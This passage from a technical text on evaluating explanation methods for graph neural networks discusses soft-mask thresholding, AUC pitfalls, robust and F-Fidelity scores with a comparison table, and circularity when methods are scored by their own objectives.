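Thresholding a soft mask can change the prediction. *Demystifying Graph Neural Network Explanations* reports that on BA-Shapes, the random graph with planted houses, thresholding changed the predicted class for 19% of GNNExplainer's explanations and 18% of PGExplainer's. For nodes at the top of a house, it changed the class for 66% of GNNExplainer's six-edge explanations.

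The results also depend heavily on the explanation size, which Ying and colleagues took from the known motif. For the top node, GNNExplainer's recall (the share of motif edges found) was 0.65 with a threshold of 6 and 0.98 with a threshold of 20.

Accuracy scores for soft masks can also overstate how well a method finds the motif. Suppose a graph has 200 edges, six of them in the motif, and a method ranks six wrong edges first and the six motif edges next. The AUC, which is the chance that a random motif edge outranks a random outside edge, is still 188/194, or 0.97, but an explanation made of the top six edges would contain none of the motif. In the same paper, GNNExplainer's AUC for the shoulder nodes of the house was 0.98, while the area under the precision-recall curve, which penalises such errors, was 0.51.

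### Fidelity scores that delete fewer edges

A more basic problem is that the network may never have been trained on graphs that consist of just the explanation. Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Robust Fidelity for Evaluating Explainability of Graph Neural Networks*, start from the quantity that a fidelity score should track, which is the mutual information between the network's output and the rest of the graph, among graphs that contain the explanation. A good explanation has few edges and makes this quantity almost zero. The quantity is conditioned on the graph containing the explanation, whether or not the explainer would select it there, so the selection can't leak information about the output. If an explanation is also the one selected for every graph that contains it, the quantity equals $I(\hat Y;G)-I(\hat Y;G_S)$, where $\hat Y$ is the network's output, $G$ is the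 graph and $G_S$ is its explanation. Minimising it then maximises the mutual information between explanation and output.

Nobody can compute this for realistic graphs, so they modify the fidelity scores instead. For $\mathrm{Fid}_+$ they delete each explanation edge with probability 0.1, and for $\mathrm{Fid}_-$ they keep the whole explanation and each remaining edge with probability 0.9, so the edited graphs stay close to ordinary ones. To test the scores, they damage the planted motifs by deleting some edges and adding others, then compare each score's ranking with the known amount of damage. A correct $\mathrm{Fid}_+$ has a rank correlation of −1 with the damage, and a correct $\mathrm{Fid}_-$ has +1.

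| Network and dataset | $\mathrm{Fid}_+$ | Robust $\mathrm{Fid}_+$ | $\mathrm{Fid}_-$ | Robust $\mathrm{Fid}_-$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN, Tree-Cycles | 0.229 | −0.990 | −0.210 | 0.990 |
| GCN, Tree-Grid | 0.095 | −1.000 | 0.457 | 1.000 |
| GCN, BA-2motifs | −0.924 | −1.000 | 0.819 | 1.000 |
| GCN, MUTAG | −0.190 | −1.000 | −0.276 | 1.000 |
| GIN, Tree-Cycles | 0.200 | −1.000 | −0.229 | 1.000 |
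| GIN, Tree-Grid | 1.000 | 1.000 | −1.000 | −0.993 |
| GIN, BA-2motifs | −0.838 | −1.000 | 0.905 | 1.000 |
| GIN, MUTAG | −1.000 | −1.000 | 0.886 | 1.000 |

The improvement is large, but the scores no longer measure only the information in the subgraph. For the two-edge NO₂ group in the mutagenicity data, 81% of the random deletions remove neither edge, so the score's value means little and only the ranking is useful. The comparisons also hold the share of added edges fixed, so they test whether a score responds to missing motif edges, but not whether it responds to superfluous ones.

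On Tree-Grid with a GIN, every fidelity score ranked the explanations backwards relative to the planted answer. Zheng and colleagues suspect that this network generalises poorly on the task. The network may also not rely on the grid, in which case a faithful score should disagree with the planted answer.

*F-Fidelity* (Zheng, Shirani and colleagues, 2024) is a follow-up for networks that react badly even to small deletions. It fine-tunes a copy of the network on inputs with random parts hidden, much as EVAL-X is trained, and never hides more during the test than during the fine-tuning. To check the test, Zheng, Shirani and colleagues added increasing amounts of noise to heatmaps, so that they knew the correct ranking. One check used CIFAR-100 photographs and heatmaps from GradCAM, a gradient-based method. When the most important pixels are deleted first, the correlation between score and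 noise level should be −1. It was 0.81 for plain fidelity and 0.99 for ROAR, so both rated noisier heatmaps as better. It was 0.20 for the earlier robust scores and −0.60 for F-Fidelity. When the least important pixels were deleted first, all four ranked the heatmaps correctly.

### Scoring a method by what it optimised

Many perturbation methods search for the features that these tests score highly, so evaluating them this way is circular. GNNExplainer's one-class objective is close to $\mathrm{Fid}_-$, and Zorro maximises its own fidelity measure. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) has the same problem, because it optimises the area under the insertion and deletion curves and then compares methods by the difference between the two areas. It also tries a second filler and another metric, the smallest perturbation that changes the predicted class, but that metric is also a deletion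 test.

Some metrics favor certain methods by construction. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) gives the example of checking whether importance scores add up to the change in the output, which some methods guarantee. The study of language-model attributions notes that Value Zeroing, which scores a feature by the effect of setting it to zero, should in theory be unbeatable if the test measures changes in probability. That study counts class flips instead, which weakens the advantage.

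Scoring a method by its own objective shows how well the search works if the objective is right, but any error in the objective affects both the search and the test. For the pneumonia network that reacts to a temperature of 0 °C, a search with zeros as filler selects the cough. An insertion test with the same filler confirms the choice, because the network gives pneumonia a probability of 0.90 when only the cough is kept. *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025) examines a related problem by optimising the insertion curve directly and then inspecting the network's hidden computation. A high insertion score shows that the kept pixels can make the network confident, but the network may reach that confidence through different hidden computation than on the complete image.

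An independent evaluator trained on random masks avoids the circularity because it has no connection to the method under test. However, it is a different model from the original network, so it may rely on a duplicate feature that the network ignores.

Planted features leave the original network unchanged, but the network may not use them as intended. In *Demystifying Graph Neural Network Explanations*, the average entropy of the prediction for shoulder nodes was 0.96 with the planted house alone and 0.93 with all the input available to the network. For top nodes it was 1.21 with the house and 1.25 with the node alone, so the house hardly reduced the uncertainty. The paper proposes using the smallest motif that is enough for the network as the reference instead, but this still depends on the network's output for a fragment it was not trained on.
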